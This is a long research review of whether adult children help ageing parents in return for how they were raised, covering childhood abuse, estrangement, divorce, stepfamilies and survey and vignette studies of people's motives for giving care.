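Almost all of this evidence relies on adults' memories of how their parents treated them. *A Prospective Study on Child Abuse and Elder Mistreatment* (Herrenkohl, Roberto and colleagues, 2021) used records made in childhood, but it measured how adult children mistreat their mothers, not how much they help them.

The study began in the 1970s with 457 children between 18 months and 6 years old. Child welfare agencies were involved with 54 percent of them because of abuse or neglect, and more than 60 percent of the families lived below the poverty line. The researchers measured abuse by whether the child had an agency record and by what the parents, mostly mothers, admitted to in interviews when the children were in preschool and again at primary school. The researchers scored 12 severe practices, such as burning or biting a child, or hitting one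 hard enough to bruise.

By 2019–20 the participants were about 46, and 303 remained in the study. The analysis covers the 200 who were still in contact with their mother or the woman who had raised them. They reported whether, in the past year, they had insulted her or done something to spite her, threatened or tried to hit her, or taken her money or belongings.

Both measures of childhood abuse predicted mistreatment of the mother. The correlation was 0.21 for agency records and 0.24 for parents' own reports, so each measure alone accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in mistreatment. Nearly all the mistreatment was verbal. Up to 12 percent of participants had engaged in the most common kinds, while 1.5 percent had tried to hit their mother and 1 percent had exploited her.

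After adjustment for sex, race, age and childhood social class, people whom an agency had recorded as abused or neglected children reported 0.21 more kinds of mistreatment than people without such a record. The average for everyone was 0.26. If about half of the 200 had a record, as in the original sample, the average would be roughly 0.36 for those with a record and 0.15 for those without. At most 36 percent of those with a record would then have reported any mistreatment, so at least six in ten would have reported no insults, threats or theft in the past year, although some may not have admitted them.

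The researchers then added depression and problems with alcohol or drugs, first in adolescence and then in adulthood:

| Predictor of mistreating the mother | Childhood measures only | With adolescent and adult problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency record | 0.17* | 0.13 |
| Abuse reported by parents | 0.22* | 0.17* |
| Substance problems in adolescence | | 0.15* |
| Substance problems in adulthood | | 0.18* |

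The numbers are standardised coefficients, and asterisks mark statistically significant results. Of the measures of abuse, only the parents' reports remained significant, but this doesn't show that agency records are irrelevant. The two final coefficients are close, and the parents' score carries more information because it ranges from 0 to 52, while a record is either present or absent. Abuse may also lead to mistreatment partly through substance problems, in which case adjusting for them would remove part of the effect of abuse.

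Herrenkohl and colleagues mention revenge and imitation as possible explanations. Revenge would be a kind of reciprocity, with harm returned for harm. With imitation, a man who learned as a child that angry people shout might shout at his wife and his boss as well as his mother. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because they didn't compare how participants treated their mothers with how they treated other people. They also didn't ask whether the mothers were still insulting their children.

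The mistreatment figures also don't show that abused children gave less help, because the same person can mistreat a parent and help them. About 21 percent of the 200 were helping their parents with such things as housework, appointments or money, but Herrenkohl and colleagues don't compare how many of the abused and how many of the others gave this help.

Carers in Wisconsin showed a milder form of the same coldness. In *Childhood Abuse and Caregiving for Perpetrating Parents*, Goldberg, Kong and Moorman (2021) analysed 969 people who had cared for their mothers and 280 who had cared for their fathers. Carers whose mothers had abused them felt less close to their mothers. Together with the drop in emotional support in MIDUS, this suggests that abuse by a mother reduces the warmth of her children's help more reliably than its frequency.

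### People who have broken off contact

Herrenkohl and colleagues left out 103 of the 303 people they still followed. Some of their mothers had presumably died, but others had probably broken off contact. This matters because estrangement is one of the main ways in which a child can refuse to help. Here is an invented example in which 30 of 100 abused adults and 5 of 100 others no longer see their mother:

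| | Not abused | Abused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still in contact | 95 | 70 |
| Help their mother | 38 | 28 |
| Helpers among those in contact | 40% | 40% |
| Helpers among everyone | 38% | 28% |

The abusive mothers are about a quarter less likely to get help, but a researcher who studied only people in contact with their mothers would conclude that abuse makes no difference. A sample made up only of carers is even worse for this purpose, since everyone in it helps. Kong and Moorman's MIDUS sample avoids much of the problem because people needed only a living mother to be included, so an estranged daughter who took part would count as giving no hours of help.

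The effect on the mistreatment result is harder to predict. If the angriest people have cut contact, those who remain get on better with their mothers than abused people in general, and the link between abuse and mistreatment looks weaker than it would if everybody had stayed in touch. This seems more likely than the reverse. However, leaving takes money and somewhere to go. A woman with an addiction who depends on her mother for rent may stay and fight with her, while her calmer sister moves away. The abused people still in contact would then be more hostile than abused people in general, and the link would look too strong.

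Little of this research measures how often abuse leads to estrangement. The lower family contact that Kong, Moorman and colleagues found in 2019 is consistent with estrangement, but their question covered siblings and children as well as parents, and less contact is not the same as none. *A Risk in Caring for Abusive Parents* (Span, 2014), a New York Times column, adds anecdotal evidence from two readers. One, from Alaska, describes moving out of state a few years before a "terrible father" died, and being relieved at the death. The other had supervised the care of an angry mother and had lunch with her nearly every Sunday. A survey of carers would have included only the second reader.

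Estrangement also affects estimates of how much caring for an abusive parent harms the carer. People who would have found it unbearable may have refused, making it look easier than it would be for a typical survivor. But Moorman told Span she guesses that people only do it if they have to. If those who can't refuse were already more depressed or poorer, estimates would overstate the harm caused by caring.

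### Why they care anyway

Goldberg and Kong (2023), in *WHY DO I CARE?*, interviewed 22 adults aged 24 to 70 who were harmed by a parent in childhood and later cared for that parent during a serious illness or at the end of life. They identify five motives for providing care: obligation mixed with ambivalence, a wish to be different from the abuser, hope for "a second chance", beliefs that favour caring, and money.

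None of the five reasons is gratitude for a good childhood. Obligation fits Silverstein's argument that a parent who invested little can still rely on a child's sense of duty. Money fits the exchange theories, and it would motivate the child of a violent parent as well as the child of a loving one. Wanting a second chance may also involve an expected return, if the child hopes for the affection that was missing in childhood.

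Simple repayment doesn't explain why someone would care for an abusive parent out of a wish to be different from them. A woman who looks after her father because she refuses to be like him is helping partly because he was cruel. If many people felt this way, cruelty would make some children more likely to care for their parents and others less likely, and a survey could find no average effect even though childhood treatment strongly influenced both groups.

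Feelings of duty seem to be weaker after abuse, but not absent. Kong, Kunze and colleagues cite a study of 725 MIDUS participants that linked childhood abuse to weaker feelings of obligation to family. They also describe Band-Winterstein's interviews with 25 adults who had grown up with violence between their parents. One called the parents a burden whose absence would make life easier, but added, "Once my parents, always my parents." In another study, 16 women caring for parents who had abused them described a duty to themselves as well as to others, and some saw caring as a chance to reconcile.

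*The pain of caring for a parent who abused you*, a New York Times article, reports that carers also gave practical reasons, such as having nobody else to do it, being unable to afford a paid aide, or not finding one in a small town. A woman in Florida agreed to care for her father because he had apologised for everything. The recent past may have mattered more to her than her childhood, as it did for the children in the long panel studies who grew close to their mothers after a bad adolescence.

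Low self-esteem might also keep some people helping. In the MIDUS sample of 887, people with lower self-esteem gave their mothers more support of both kinds, and Kong and Moorman suggest that anxious people may help to win approval. But abuse had no clear link with self-esteem in that sample, so this explanation doesn't apply to abused children in particular.

These interviews can't show how common each motive is. Goldberg and Kong recruited participants through social media and word of mouth, and all of them had taken part in the parent's care. People who chose not to take part may have felt the same sense of duty.

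### The cost to the helper

The most consistent finding is that carers who remembered abuse or neglect by the parent they cared for had more frequent symptoms of depression than carers with no such history. Kong and Moorman (2014), in *The Link Between Childhood Maltreatment and Caregiver Stress*, found this among 1,001 people from the same Wisconsin survey who had cared for a parent, 226 of whom remembered abuse or neglect by a parent. In the version published in 2015, the link was stronger among people who coped through avoidance and disengagement.

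A weakness of this study, as Span points out, is that it counted anyone who had ever given a parent personal care for a month or more as a carer. A man who nursed his mother ten years before the interview would count as a carer, and any depression he has may have nothing to do with the nursing.

Kong's 2017 study fixed this by using 219 MIDUS participants who had given a parent personal care within the past year. Most had answered the questions about abuse about nine years earlier, so depression during the caring could not have darkened their answers. The table gives the averages, with depressed mood on a scale from 1 to 3 and life satisfaction from 0 to 10:

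| Group | Depressed mood | Life satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carers who were never abused | 1.45 | 8.07 |
| Abused, caring for the abusive parent | 1.83 | 7.25 |
| Abused, caring for the other parent | 1.55 | 7.89 |

Abused people who weren't caring for a parent had an average depressed mood score of 1.57. Kong concludes that caring for an abusive parent does harm beyond the effects of the abuse and the ordinary strain of caring.

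The averages support this, but the adjusted results are less clear. After Kong adjusted for health, marriage, hours of care and other circumstances, carers of an abusive parent scored 0.19 higher on depressed mood than carers who were never abused, about half the original gap. Carers who were abused by one parent and looked after the other scored 0.13 higher. That gap is not much smaller, and although it wasn't statistically significant, it came from only 30 people. Life satisfaction fits Kong's conclusion better, with adjusted gaps of 0.47 points for the first group and 0.16 for the second. The survey also didn't measure how carer and parent got on at the time, so continuing insults might explain the result as well as abuse that ended decades ago.

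Daily diaries provide better evidence that helping the parent itself causes distress. Kong, Kunze and colleagues describe a study by Liu and others in which 782 MIDUS participants reported each day whom they had helped and how they felt. Those whose parents had emotionally abused them were in a worse mood on days when they helped their parents, and the effect carried over to the next day. The researchers found no such pattern when the same people helped other relatives or friends. A general tendency to be unhappy can't explain why their mood was worse on the days they helped a parent. The parent's own troubles could still explain some of the difference, because a fall or a frightening diagnosis can both upset a daughter and require her help.

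Among the 371 people caring for their mothers, the 16 percent who remembered both abuse and some affection had the worst mental health. Kong, Martire and colleagues see this as a possible sign of ambivalence, since mixed feelings towards a parent often go with distress. But this group also reported more physical abuse than the carers whose mothers had been verbally abusive and neglectful, which may explain why their mental health was worse.

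In *RETRAUMATIZATION WHEN AN ADULT CHILD CARES FOR THEIR PARENTAL PERPETRATOR* (Goldberg and Kong, 2023), 13 of the 22 people interviewed said that caring for their parent had brought the trauma back. For some, caring revived memories, and for others, the parent was still abusive. Some found it hard to touch the parent's body, as they had to when bathing and dressing them. They described fear, shame, anger and disgust like those they had felt as children, and the feelings often surprised them because they hadn't been so physically close to the parent for years.

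Caring for an abusive parent doesn't harm everyone. Tarter, Hassouneh and Rosenkranz (2020), in *Caring for Dying Parents in the Shadow of Childhood Maltreatment*, collected the life histories of 21 women who had looked after dying parents who had mistreated them. Some of the women gained a stronger sense of who they were and what they could do, while others once again had no say in what happened to them. Kong, Kunze and colleagues also stress choice, because being unable to refuse can recall the helplessness of the original abuse. Researchers could test whether choice matters by comparing survivors who could have paid for care, or left it to a brother or sister, with those who had no alternative.

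## Parental divorce and remarriage

Divorce can help show whether children return the care they received, because one parent usually loses most of the everyday time with the child while both remain the child's parents. In most divorces, the father moves out and the children stay with their mother. If support in old age depends on early parental investment, divorced fathers should get less help than other fathers, while divorced mothers should get about as much as other mothers.

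Divorce may reduce both the money and the time that parents give a child. Pezzin, Pollak and Schone (2005), in *Marital Disruption, Step Children, and Transfers to the Elderly*, treat children as a public good within a marriage, because both parents benefit from what either spends on the child. Suppose piano lessons cost 10 and are worth 7 to each parent. A couple who share their money will pay for the lessons, because they are worth 14 to them together. After a divorce, neither parent would pay 10 for something worth 7, and parents who no longer speak may not manage to split the bill.

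### Less care for fathers

In *Consequences of Parental Divorce for Adult Children's Support of their Frail Parents*, Lin (2008) used three waves of the Health and Retirement Study, with 5,099 adult biological children in the analysis of mothers and 4,029 in the analysis of fathers. Children of divorced parents were as likely as children of widowed parents to give their mothers personal care and money, but less likely to care for their fathers.

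This is the pattern that early investment would produce. Pezzin and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for divorced parents among 4,863 children of 1,593 disabled Americans who had been at least 70 in 1993. All the parents were widowed, divorced or separated, and had difficulty with at least one everyday task such as dressing or shopping. The table shows the figures before any adjustment:

| | Widowed parent | Divorced or separated parent |
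| --- | --- | --- |
| Child helped with everyday tasks in the past four weeks | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| Parent lives with this child | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Child gave over $500 in the past two years | 9.9% | 11.7% |

The difference in money could be due to chance. The differences in practical help and living together remained among children with siblings after the researchers adjusted for the parent's age, disability, wealth and other factors. The published version, *Parental Marital Disruption, Family Type, and Transfers to Disabled Elderly Parents* (2008), reports the same effects on both. But the 2005 model estimates a single effect of divorce for mothers and fathers, so it can't show whether fathers account for most of that effect.

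Both studies compared divorced parents with widowed ones because a married parent's spouse often provides much of the care. British studies that compared divorced parents with married ones had different results. In *Family Disruptions and Social Support Among Older People Across Europe*, Glaser, Tomassini and Agree (2021) describe a British study in which older divorced people were more likely than married people to get support from children living elsewhere. They suggest that once parents are old and frail, children help them whatever their marital history. But the American parents were also frail, and divorce still made a difference.

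The choice of comparison group may also explain some of the disagreement. Suppose children help 10 percent of married fathers, 20 percent of divorced fathers and 30 percent of widowed fathers. Divorced fathers would then get help twice as often as married fathers, who have wives to look after them, but a third less often than widowed fathers, who don't. Using the same accurate data, one researcher could report that divorce increases support and another that it reduces it.

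In *The Impact of Divorce on Intergenerational Support for Older Adults in China*, Zhou, Silverstein and colleagues (2025) used data from 2022 and found that divorced parents of either sex were more likely than married parents to get practical help from their children. Divorced mothers were also more likely than married mothers to get money, but divorced fathers were no more likely to get it than married fathers. Children may be responding to need, but mothers still seem to fare better than fathers.

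Divorced parents themselves may expect less help from their children. In *Expectations for future care provision in a population-based cohort of baby-boomers*, people who had divorced were less likely to name an adult child as a future provider of personal care, whether or not they had found a new partner.

### What fathers did after they left

If fathers get less support because they invested less, those who stayed involved after the divorce should get more than those who didn't. Spaan, van Gaalen and Kalmijn (2022), in *Disentangling the Long-term Effects of Divorce Circumstances on Father–Child Closeness in Adulthood*, tested this with closeness as the outcome. They analysed 1,948 Dutch adults, aged 32 on average, who had lived with their mother after their parents separated. The respondents recalled how often they had seen their father and how often he had talked to them about school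 or personal matters, helped with homework, taken them on days out, or joined them in sports.

Most of these fathers had stayed in touch but had not been very involved. More than half the children had seen their father about once a week, but the average score for involvement was 1.7 on a scale from 1 (almost never) to 4 (very often). As adults, 37 percent of the children felt close or very close to their father, and 20 percent did not feel close at all.

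A one-step increase in involvement was associated with an increase of about one point in closeness on a scale from 1 to 5 (a standardized coefficient of about 0.49). In a model that included involvement, visits and the circumstances of the divorce, the coefficients were about 0.43 for involvement and 0.10 for visits. Seeing his son every weekend may therefore have added little to their closeness if a father never asked about his son's life.

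These figures are much higher than the 0.21 that the Dunedin researchers found between family relations in adolescence and closeness to fathers at 26. Divorced fathers probably differ more in how involved they are than fathers who live at home, which would make their involvement a better predictor. But Spaan and colleagues also accept that people may remember their fathers as more involved because they are close to them now.

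Closeness also only partly predicts help. In Berger and Jammal-Abboud's German data, closeness at 35 had a total coefficient of about 0.3 for practical help to mothers. If the same holds for divorced fathers, and if the Dutch memories are accurate, involvement after the divorce would have a coefficient of about 0.15 (0.49 × 0.3) for later help. That would be small, but two or three times the German estimates for closeness in adolescence.

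The child's age at the separation is another way to test the idea, since a father who leaves earlier misses more of the childhood. But in the Dutch data, people who were at least 7 when their parents separated were no closer to their fathers as adults than people who were younger. Spaan and colleagues cite earlier work by Kalmijn and others that did find that fathers were less close to their children when they had lived together for a shorter time before the divorce.

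Temple University's *Children of divorce less likely to care for elderly parents* describes gerontologist Adam Davey's analysis of the help adult children gave their parents. He used reports from 2,087 American parents aged 50 and over about their 7,019 adult children, collected between 1987 and 1994. Divorce predicted less help with chores and other daily tasks, but disruptions to the parents' marriage early in a child's life could do less harm than disruptions in the child's adulthood. This timing counts against the investment explanation, because early disruptions should have done more harm if missed years of upbringing were the main cause.

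Davey found that children who had spent more of their lives with a divorced mother were more likely to help her in old age. This fits the idea that children repay the parent who brought them up. It could also reflect need, since a mother who has been on her own for decades may have less money and nobody else to ask.

### Divorce after the children have grown up

A father who divorces when his children are 30 has had the same opportunity to raise them as any other married father. If they still withdraw from him, the reason can't be that the divorce cut short his part in their childhood.

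Büyükkeçeci and Leopold (2024), in *Parent-child relationships following grey divorce*, followed 9,092 people aged 18 to 49 in the German Family Panel (Pairfam) for up to 13 years. All had married parents at the start, and 606 saw their parents divorce during the study. The researchers compared each person before and after the divorce and found that ties to mothers became stronger and ties to fathers weaker. The change was largest for contact, moderate for closeness and smallest for support.

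So at least part of divorced fathers' disadvantage arises without any loss of upbringing. Because the change in support was small, early investment could still explain some of the gap in care that Lin found among frail parents. But most of the Pairfam parents were also too young to need much care.

Büyükkeçeci (2025), in *Intergenerational relationships after parental divorce*, describes an American study with a similar result for contact, *The Roles of Gray Divorce and Subsequent Repartnering for Parent-Adult Child Relationships* (2022). Fathers who divorced after 50 had less frequent contact with their adult children afterwards, even though they gave their children more money. Mothers had much more frequent contact and gave no more money than before. If children simply returned what they received, the fathers should have had more contact after giving more money. However, the fathers may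 have given money because they felt their children becoming distant.

Glaser and colleagues report that a 2007 study by Kalmijn found less contact with children, and less practical help from them, among widowed fathers than among married ones. Widowers haven't left their families, so the difference may have another cause. In many families, the mother may be the one who phones, remembers birthdays and invites everyone to lunch, and the father sees his children because he is there too. He would lose this contact whether she died or divorced him.

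Lin's comparison removes much of this problem, because the widowed fathers had lost their wives too, but it introduces another. A widowed father's children usually have no other parent to look after, while a divorced father's children may have a mother who also needs help. Since women tend to outlive men, divorced fathers will face this competition more often than divorced mothers do. Some of the difference between divorced and widowed fathers could therefore come from children who are willing to help both parents but only have time for one.

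### Families that were already distant

Parents who divorce may already have had weaker ties to their children. In a larger Pairfam sample of 10,418 adults, 700 of whose parents divorced, Büyükkeçeci found that the risk of divorce was higher where parent and child had little contact or didn't feel close. Comparing divorced with widowed fathers would then overstate the effect of divorce, because some of the distance was there before it.

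This selection is less straightforward for support. Parents whose children gave them little help had a higher risk of divorce than those whose children gave a moderate amount, but the risk was highest among parents whose children gave the most. Perhaps some of these children were helping a parent cope with an unhappy marriage.

Selection alone can't explain the changes after a late divorce. Büyükkeçeci found no significant change in the relationships in the year before the divorce, but contact, closeness and practical help all fell in the year it happened. The size of the effect also varied widely. Divorce reduced contact by about a fifth of a standard deviation at the bottom of the contact scale, but had no clear effect in roughly the top two fifths. Practical help fell only in about the lower half of its scale, and emotional support didn't clearly change at any level.

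This suggests that investment could also matter because a father who has built a good relationship with his children may keep it through a divorce, while one who relied on his wife to maintain it may not. The study can't confirm that fathers built these relationships when their children were young, because it measured the relationships only after the children had grown up.

### Distance, new partners and loyalty to the mother

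Davey attributes the effects of divorce to "what happens afterward such as geographical separation". Berger and Jammal-Abboud found that distance reduced support even for mothers. By about age 35, children whose parents had separated lived farther from their mothers, and sons gave them slightly less practical help because of this distance (coefficient −0.05). Most of these mothers had presumably continued raising their sons after the separation, so low maternal investment is unlikely to explain the reduced help.

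Spaan and colleagues had official addresses for both parents when the children were 15 to 18, so their measure of distance didn't depend on memory. Children whose parents lived more than 10 kilometres apart had seen their father less often, but were no less emotionally close to him as adults. Distances in the Netherlands are short, and a teenager can cycle 10 kilometres, so the finding may not hold where parents live much farther apart. We can also infer little from it about practical help in old age, which depends on where father and child live by then.

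The effect of a new partner is harder to separate from that of investment, because a new partner can reduce investment. Noël-Miller (2013), in *Repartnering Following Divorce*, studied 1,917 American fathers who had divorced and their 4,997 adult children from the earlier relationship. Fathers with a new partner had less contact with these children and gave them less money than fathers who had stayed single, partly because they had new children or stepchildren. In the Dutch data, closeness was 0.23 points lower when the father had a new partner, and lower involvement and fewer visits during childhood accounted for about 42 percent of this difference. Adjusting for remarriage would therefore remove some of the effect of investment, as adjusting for distance can.

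Weak ties with children may also lead to remarriage. *Adult Child Proximity and Repartnering Among Parents After Gray Divorce* (Brown, Lin and Mellencamp, 2022) found that divorced Americans with a child living within 10 miles were less likely to move in with a new partner than those with no child nearby. *Parent–Adult Child Relationships and Repartnering After Gray Divorce* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the same for parents who had frequent contact with their children. A lonely father may look for a new wife because his children don't visit, and a survey ten years later would make the remarriage look like the reason they don't.

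Davey's results suggest that the timing of a remarriage matters too. Children were more likely to help a father who had remarried when they were young, and less likely to help one who had remarried when they were adults. This may be because young children grow up thinking of their stepmother's house as a second home, while adult children may see her as a stranger who will inherit the family home. Or a father who remarried late may need less help from his children because he has a healthy wife to look after him.

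Conflict between the parents had a larger total effect on closeness than distance did. Each additional point on a four-point scale of conflict before the separation was associated with 0.28 points less closeness to the father, and his involvement and visits accounted for 62 percent of this. The rest could reflect loyalty to the mother, since children often feel pressure to take sides when their parents fight. Children could also be responding to how their father treated them and not just to his absence, since a man who shouted at his wife may have shouted at them too. Glaser and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether blame for the break-up, lost contact or remarriage matters most.

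*Divorce and adult children's perceptions of family obligations* linked divorce to stronger norms of family obligation in the Netherlands, so a weaker sense of duty is a less promising explanation, at least there.

### Stepchildren

Stepparents allow the opposite comparison, because some of them did much of the work of raising a child who is not biologically theirs. They are also common. *The Future Availability of Family Caregivers* cites an estimate that in 2012, 40 percent of American couples with at least one partner aged 51 or over were in stepfamilies.

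Stepchildren help much less than biological children do. In Pezzin and colleagues' sample, 3.1 percent of stepchildren with siblings helped with everyday tasks, compared with 14.6 percent of biological children with siblings. Among only children, the figures were 17.9 and 36.5 percent. Davey found that parents were half as likely to get support from a child who wasn't biologically theirs. *The Enduring Strength of Biology and Gender* (Patterson, Schoeni and colleagues, 2020) used the 2015 National Health and Aging Trends Study and found that biological daughters were the most likely to help an ageing parent, followed by biological sons, stepdaughters and stepsons.

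The University of Michigan's *High-need older adults in stepfamilies less likely to receive help from children* (2022) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 people in the same survey, which looked at the whole family instead of one child at a time. Older adults with care needs who had only biological children were more than twice as likely to get care from their children as those who had any stepchildren. Yet about half of each group had unmet needs, such as going without a shower or a hot meal.

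Kin selection and early investment would both predict the difference between biological children and stepchildren. Stepchildren's duties to another parent could also explain it, as they could for the stepchildren in Henretta and Soldo's study. Pezzin and colleagues couldn't tell how or when the step-relationships began, or whether the stepchildren had other parents in need.

Time spent together seems to matter even without a biological tie. *Parental Investment by Birth Fathers and Stepfathers* cites two Dutch studies in which children who had lived longer with a stepfather were closer to him and saw him more often after they left home. This fits the investment explanation, though it concerns closeness and contact, not care. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because a stepfather who gets on badly with the children may not stay long.

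Remarriage might also affect how much a parent's own children help. *Non-Financial Support Provided to Parents in Stepfamilies* (Kalbarczyk, 2021) found that across Europe, children in stepfamilies gave parents less practical help than children in intact families did. In the American data, however, biological children whose parent also had stepchildren helped about as much as others, and those whose siblings were all stepchildren helped more. Pezzin and colleagues suggest that these children were making up for the help they expected their stepsiblings not to give.

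### Records of who brought up the child

A good test of the investment explanation would measure prospectively where the child lived after the separation and what each parent did. It would also measure how close parent and child were beforehand, and follow them until the parent was frail. Pezzin and colleagues studied frail parents and measured the help they received, but their survey didn't record when the parents had divorced. Spaan and colleagues had data on where the children had lived and asked detailed questions about parental involvement, but the answers came from memory, and the study didn't measure help.

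Spaan and colleagues excluded 160 people whose parents had shared the care after separating and 328 who had lived only with their father, but these families may be the most informative. If investment matters, fathers who shared the care should later get more help than fathers who moved out, and mothers should get less help than fathers if the child lived only with the father. If mothers get more help in both kinds of family, some other difference between mothers and fathers must explain it.

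Even this comparison would have a weakness, because parents who agree to share the care probably quarrel less and were probably more devoted to begin with. It would help to compare children whose parents separated just before a change in custody law with those whose parents separated just after it, since the two groups of couples should be much alike.

*Do Stepchildren Provide Dementia Care to Aging Biological Parents* (Silverstein, Lee and Lakomy, 2024) covers part of this question for stepparents. It uses the Californian Longitudinal Study of Generations to examine whether stepchildren who felt in early adulthood that a stepparent was like family increase their care faster as that stepparent becomes disabled or develops dementia. The care data run from 1997 to 2022. As in the other analyses of these families, the earliest answers come from early adulthood, not childhood.

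Shared care has become more common in the Netherlands since the people in the Dutch survey were children, so future samples will include many more fathers who kept raising their children after divorce. Researchers will have to wait to learn how much these children help their fathers in old age, because even the fathers in the existing survey were probably only about 60 when their children answered it in 2017, and most won't need care until the late 2030s.

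## Asking people what they owe and why they help

Studies of divorced parents can identify who gets less help, but researchers have to infer the children's reasons. Other researchers ask people directly, either what grown children in general owe their parents or why they help their own. If people know their reasons and are willing to admit them, their answers allow a direct comparison of reciprocity, filial obligation and affection as motives.

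### Invented families

The family researchers Lawrence Ganong and Marilyn Coleman use vignettes, short stories about invented families, to study beliefs about duty. In one of their projects, according to the research grant database Grantome, each story has two to five paragraphs, and in each paragraph an older person needs help, such as physical care or money, from a younger relative. The older person may be a parent or a stepparent, and may get on well or badly with the younger one. The stories also differ in how urgent the need is, what resources and other commitments people have, and how much the two have helped each other before.

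In real families, a father who is close to his son often also lives nearby and has paid for his education, so the effects of these facts are hard to separate. In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of a story, and the fathers who get on with their sons are otherwise identical to the fathers who don't. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the changed fact.

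Suppose 400 people hear about a man of 75 who can't afford a home help, with 100 people hearing each version. The invented figures below show how many say that the younger man should pay:

| | They get on well | They hardly speak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Father | 70% | 60% |
| Stepfather | 50% | 20% |

On average, being the father instead of the stepfather adds 30 percentage points, and getting on well adds 20. But getting on well adds 10 points for a father and 30 for a stepfather. People in this example think that a son should help his father almost regardless of how they get on, but that whether he should help a stepfather depends on their relationship.

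*Financial responsibilities toward older parents and stepparents following divorce and remarriage* (2009) presented a national sample of 1,121 Americans with a story about an older parent or stepparent who needed money, and asked whether an adult child should help. Respondents mostly explained their answers by citing the duty to help kin, whether the child could afford it, and reciprocity. After the older person in the story divorced or remarried, fewer respondents thought the child was responsible, and they cited these reasons less often. They more often mentioned how well the two got on, whether the older person was to blame for needing money, and a weaker duty to kin.

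Reciprocity is therefore one of the usual reasons people give for helping, which supports the idea that they see a parent's earlier help as creating a debt. But the divorces in the story happened late in life, after the child had grown up. If people thought of support mainly as repayment for their upbringing, a late divorce should hardly have changed what the child owed. Perhaps respondents thought that a new husband or wife should now provide the support, or that a parent who breaks up the family loses some of their claim to help.

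The reasons people give are also weaker evidence than the effects of the facts in the story. Respondents are assigned a story at random, but they choose which reason to mention, and may mention one that made little difference to their answer. Blame seems to be one such reason. *Responsibility Inferences and Judgments About Helping Older Parents and Stepparents* (Ganong, Russell and colleagues, 2019) tested its effect in an online survey of 252 adults, starting from the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory that people are less willing to help someone who caused their own problem. When the older person was at fault, respondents expected less help from the family only under some conditions, and they never thought the obligation to kin was smaller.

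So people may think a son still ought to help a father who gambled away his savings, even when they don't expect him to. However, the smaller study, with 252 people, could easily have missed a modest effect of blame. If half of them heard that the father was at fault and everyone answered a single yes-or-no question, the two halves would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 1,121 people, about 6 points would be enough.

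Ganong summed up the results as "affection trumps blame" in a University of Missouri press release, *When deciding to care for aging parents affection trumps blame*. He added that blame mattered least when the person felt a strong family bond with the older adult. But blame here means the older adult's responsibility for being in need. A father who gambled away his savings may still have been a loving parent, so these results don't show that people would excuse violence or neglect.

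Another limit of vignettes is that respondents don't have to act on their answers. Someone who says an invented son should pay for a home help might find reasons not to pay when his own father needs one.

### Agreement in principle and in law

Researchers writing on The Society Pages, a social science website, describe more than 20 vignette studies over two decades. They report that most Americans agree in principle that grown children should look after their old parents. They also say this belief is so widespread that most states have filial responsibility laws, which define what younger relatives owe ageing parents and grandparents.

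The laws are some evidence of a public norm, but legislatures may also pass such laws to save public money. German authorities, for example, mostly invoke the duty over payments for care services. Where a law excuses children whose parents abandoned them, the duty depends partly on how the parent acted first, so the law includes some reciprocity as well as obligation.

Agreement with this general principle is also weak evidence, because it leaves out the details that make real cases hard. Someone who agrees that children should look after their parents may be imagining a kind mother and a daughter with a spare room. In the 2009 study, people were less sure when there had been a divorce or remarriage.

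### People's own reasons

Cox and Soldo (2004), in *Motivation for Money and Care That Adult Children Provide for Parents*, asked about motives as bluntly as a survey can. They used a set of questions that took three or four minutes, which interviewers put to 1,133 randomly chosen participants in the American Health and Retirement Study in 2000. The participants were about 53 or older, so many were describing help they had given to parents who had since died. The table shows how many agreed with each statement:

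| Statement | Agreed |
| --- | --- |
| I do or did for my parents what they did for me | 58% |
| I do or did for my parents what they did for theirs | 46% |
| I do for my children what my parents did for me | 65% |
| I don't or didn't do for my parents what I saw them do for theirs | 11% |

The statement doesn't mention a reason, so the 58 percent who agreed with it may not all believe in reciprocity. A woman whose parents did little for her, and who does little for them, could truthfully agree. A woman who had a cold childhood and now bathes her mother every day would have to disagree, and so might one whose loving parents needed much more care than she ever did. Cox and Soldo raise a similar problem with the statement about children. Parents may pay for college because they can afford it, as their own parents could, without intending to carry on a tradition.

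More people agreed about their children than about their parents, which suggests that people may return early care by passing it on. Sociologists call this generalised exchange, where A helps B and B then helps C instead of A. A daughter who is grateful for her upbringing may give her own children the same and feel she owes her mother nothing more. Her mother's early care would then have mattered a great deal to her, even though it brought her mother no help in old age.

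Far fewer people, about one in five men and one in six women, agreed or gave a neutral answer to the statement that they help only relatives and friends who have helped them in the past. Most people therefore seem to consider an earlier favour a reason to help, but not a requirement. This would explain why some adults help parents who neglected them, although some people may have avoided agreeing with the statement because it sounds mean.

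Cox and Soldo found many signs that people gave answers that flattered them. For example, 97 percent claimed to try to be thoughtful. Small changes in wording also changed the answers a lot. 84 percent wanted to be remembered as the one who was always there for the family, but nearly half denied being hurt when nobody recognised their help. And 18 percent said their family sometimes pressed them to do more than they wanted, but only 3 percent admitted resenting having to help.

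This bias makes the unflattering answers more believable. Few people would invent pressure from relatives to look good, so 18 percent is more likely to be too low than too high. Pressure also doesn't fit neatly under reciprocity, obligation or affection. A son may drive his mother to the clinic because his sister will be furious if he doesn't, even if he feels no debt or duty to his mother and little affection for her. The published version, *Motives for Care that Adult Children Provide to Parents* (2013), lists other possible motives, including guilt and a desire for recognition.

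### Several reasons at once

In longer interviews, people can explain why they help, and most give more than one reason. *Motives of Intergeneration Support in Lithuania* (Gedvilait-Kordušien, 2011) analysed 42 interviews with parents and adult children who gave or received support. Every interview contained several motives. People talked about paying back, investing and owing, often along with love.

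One 39-year-old woman, whom the study calls Akvilė, had received money from her parents to buy a flat. They told her they would come to live with her if they ever had problems, and she felt she had to say they could. She joked that by giving her the flat they had secured a place for themselves. Her sister looks after their grandmother, who has promised the sister a flat. But Akvilė also said that family relations would be the same without any flats. If a survey made her choose between love and exchange, either answer would be misleading.

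In *Life Course Pathways Into Intergenerational Caregiving*, many Austrian carers and the people they cared for also described care as a return for past help. One woman's parents had helped her through a divorce, and her mother had looked after her young child from the end of afternoon childcare until the daughter got home. The daughter described her care for her mother as "what she is getting back now". Another woman had raised her grandson, who told her that it was his turn to be there for her.

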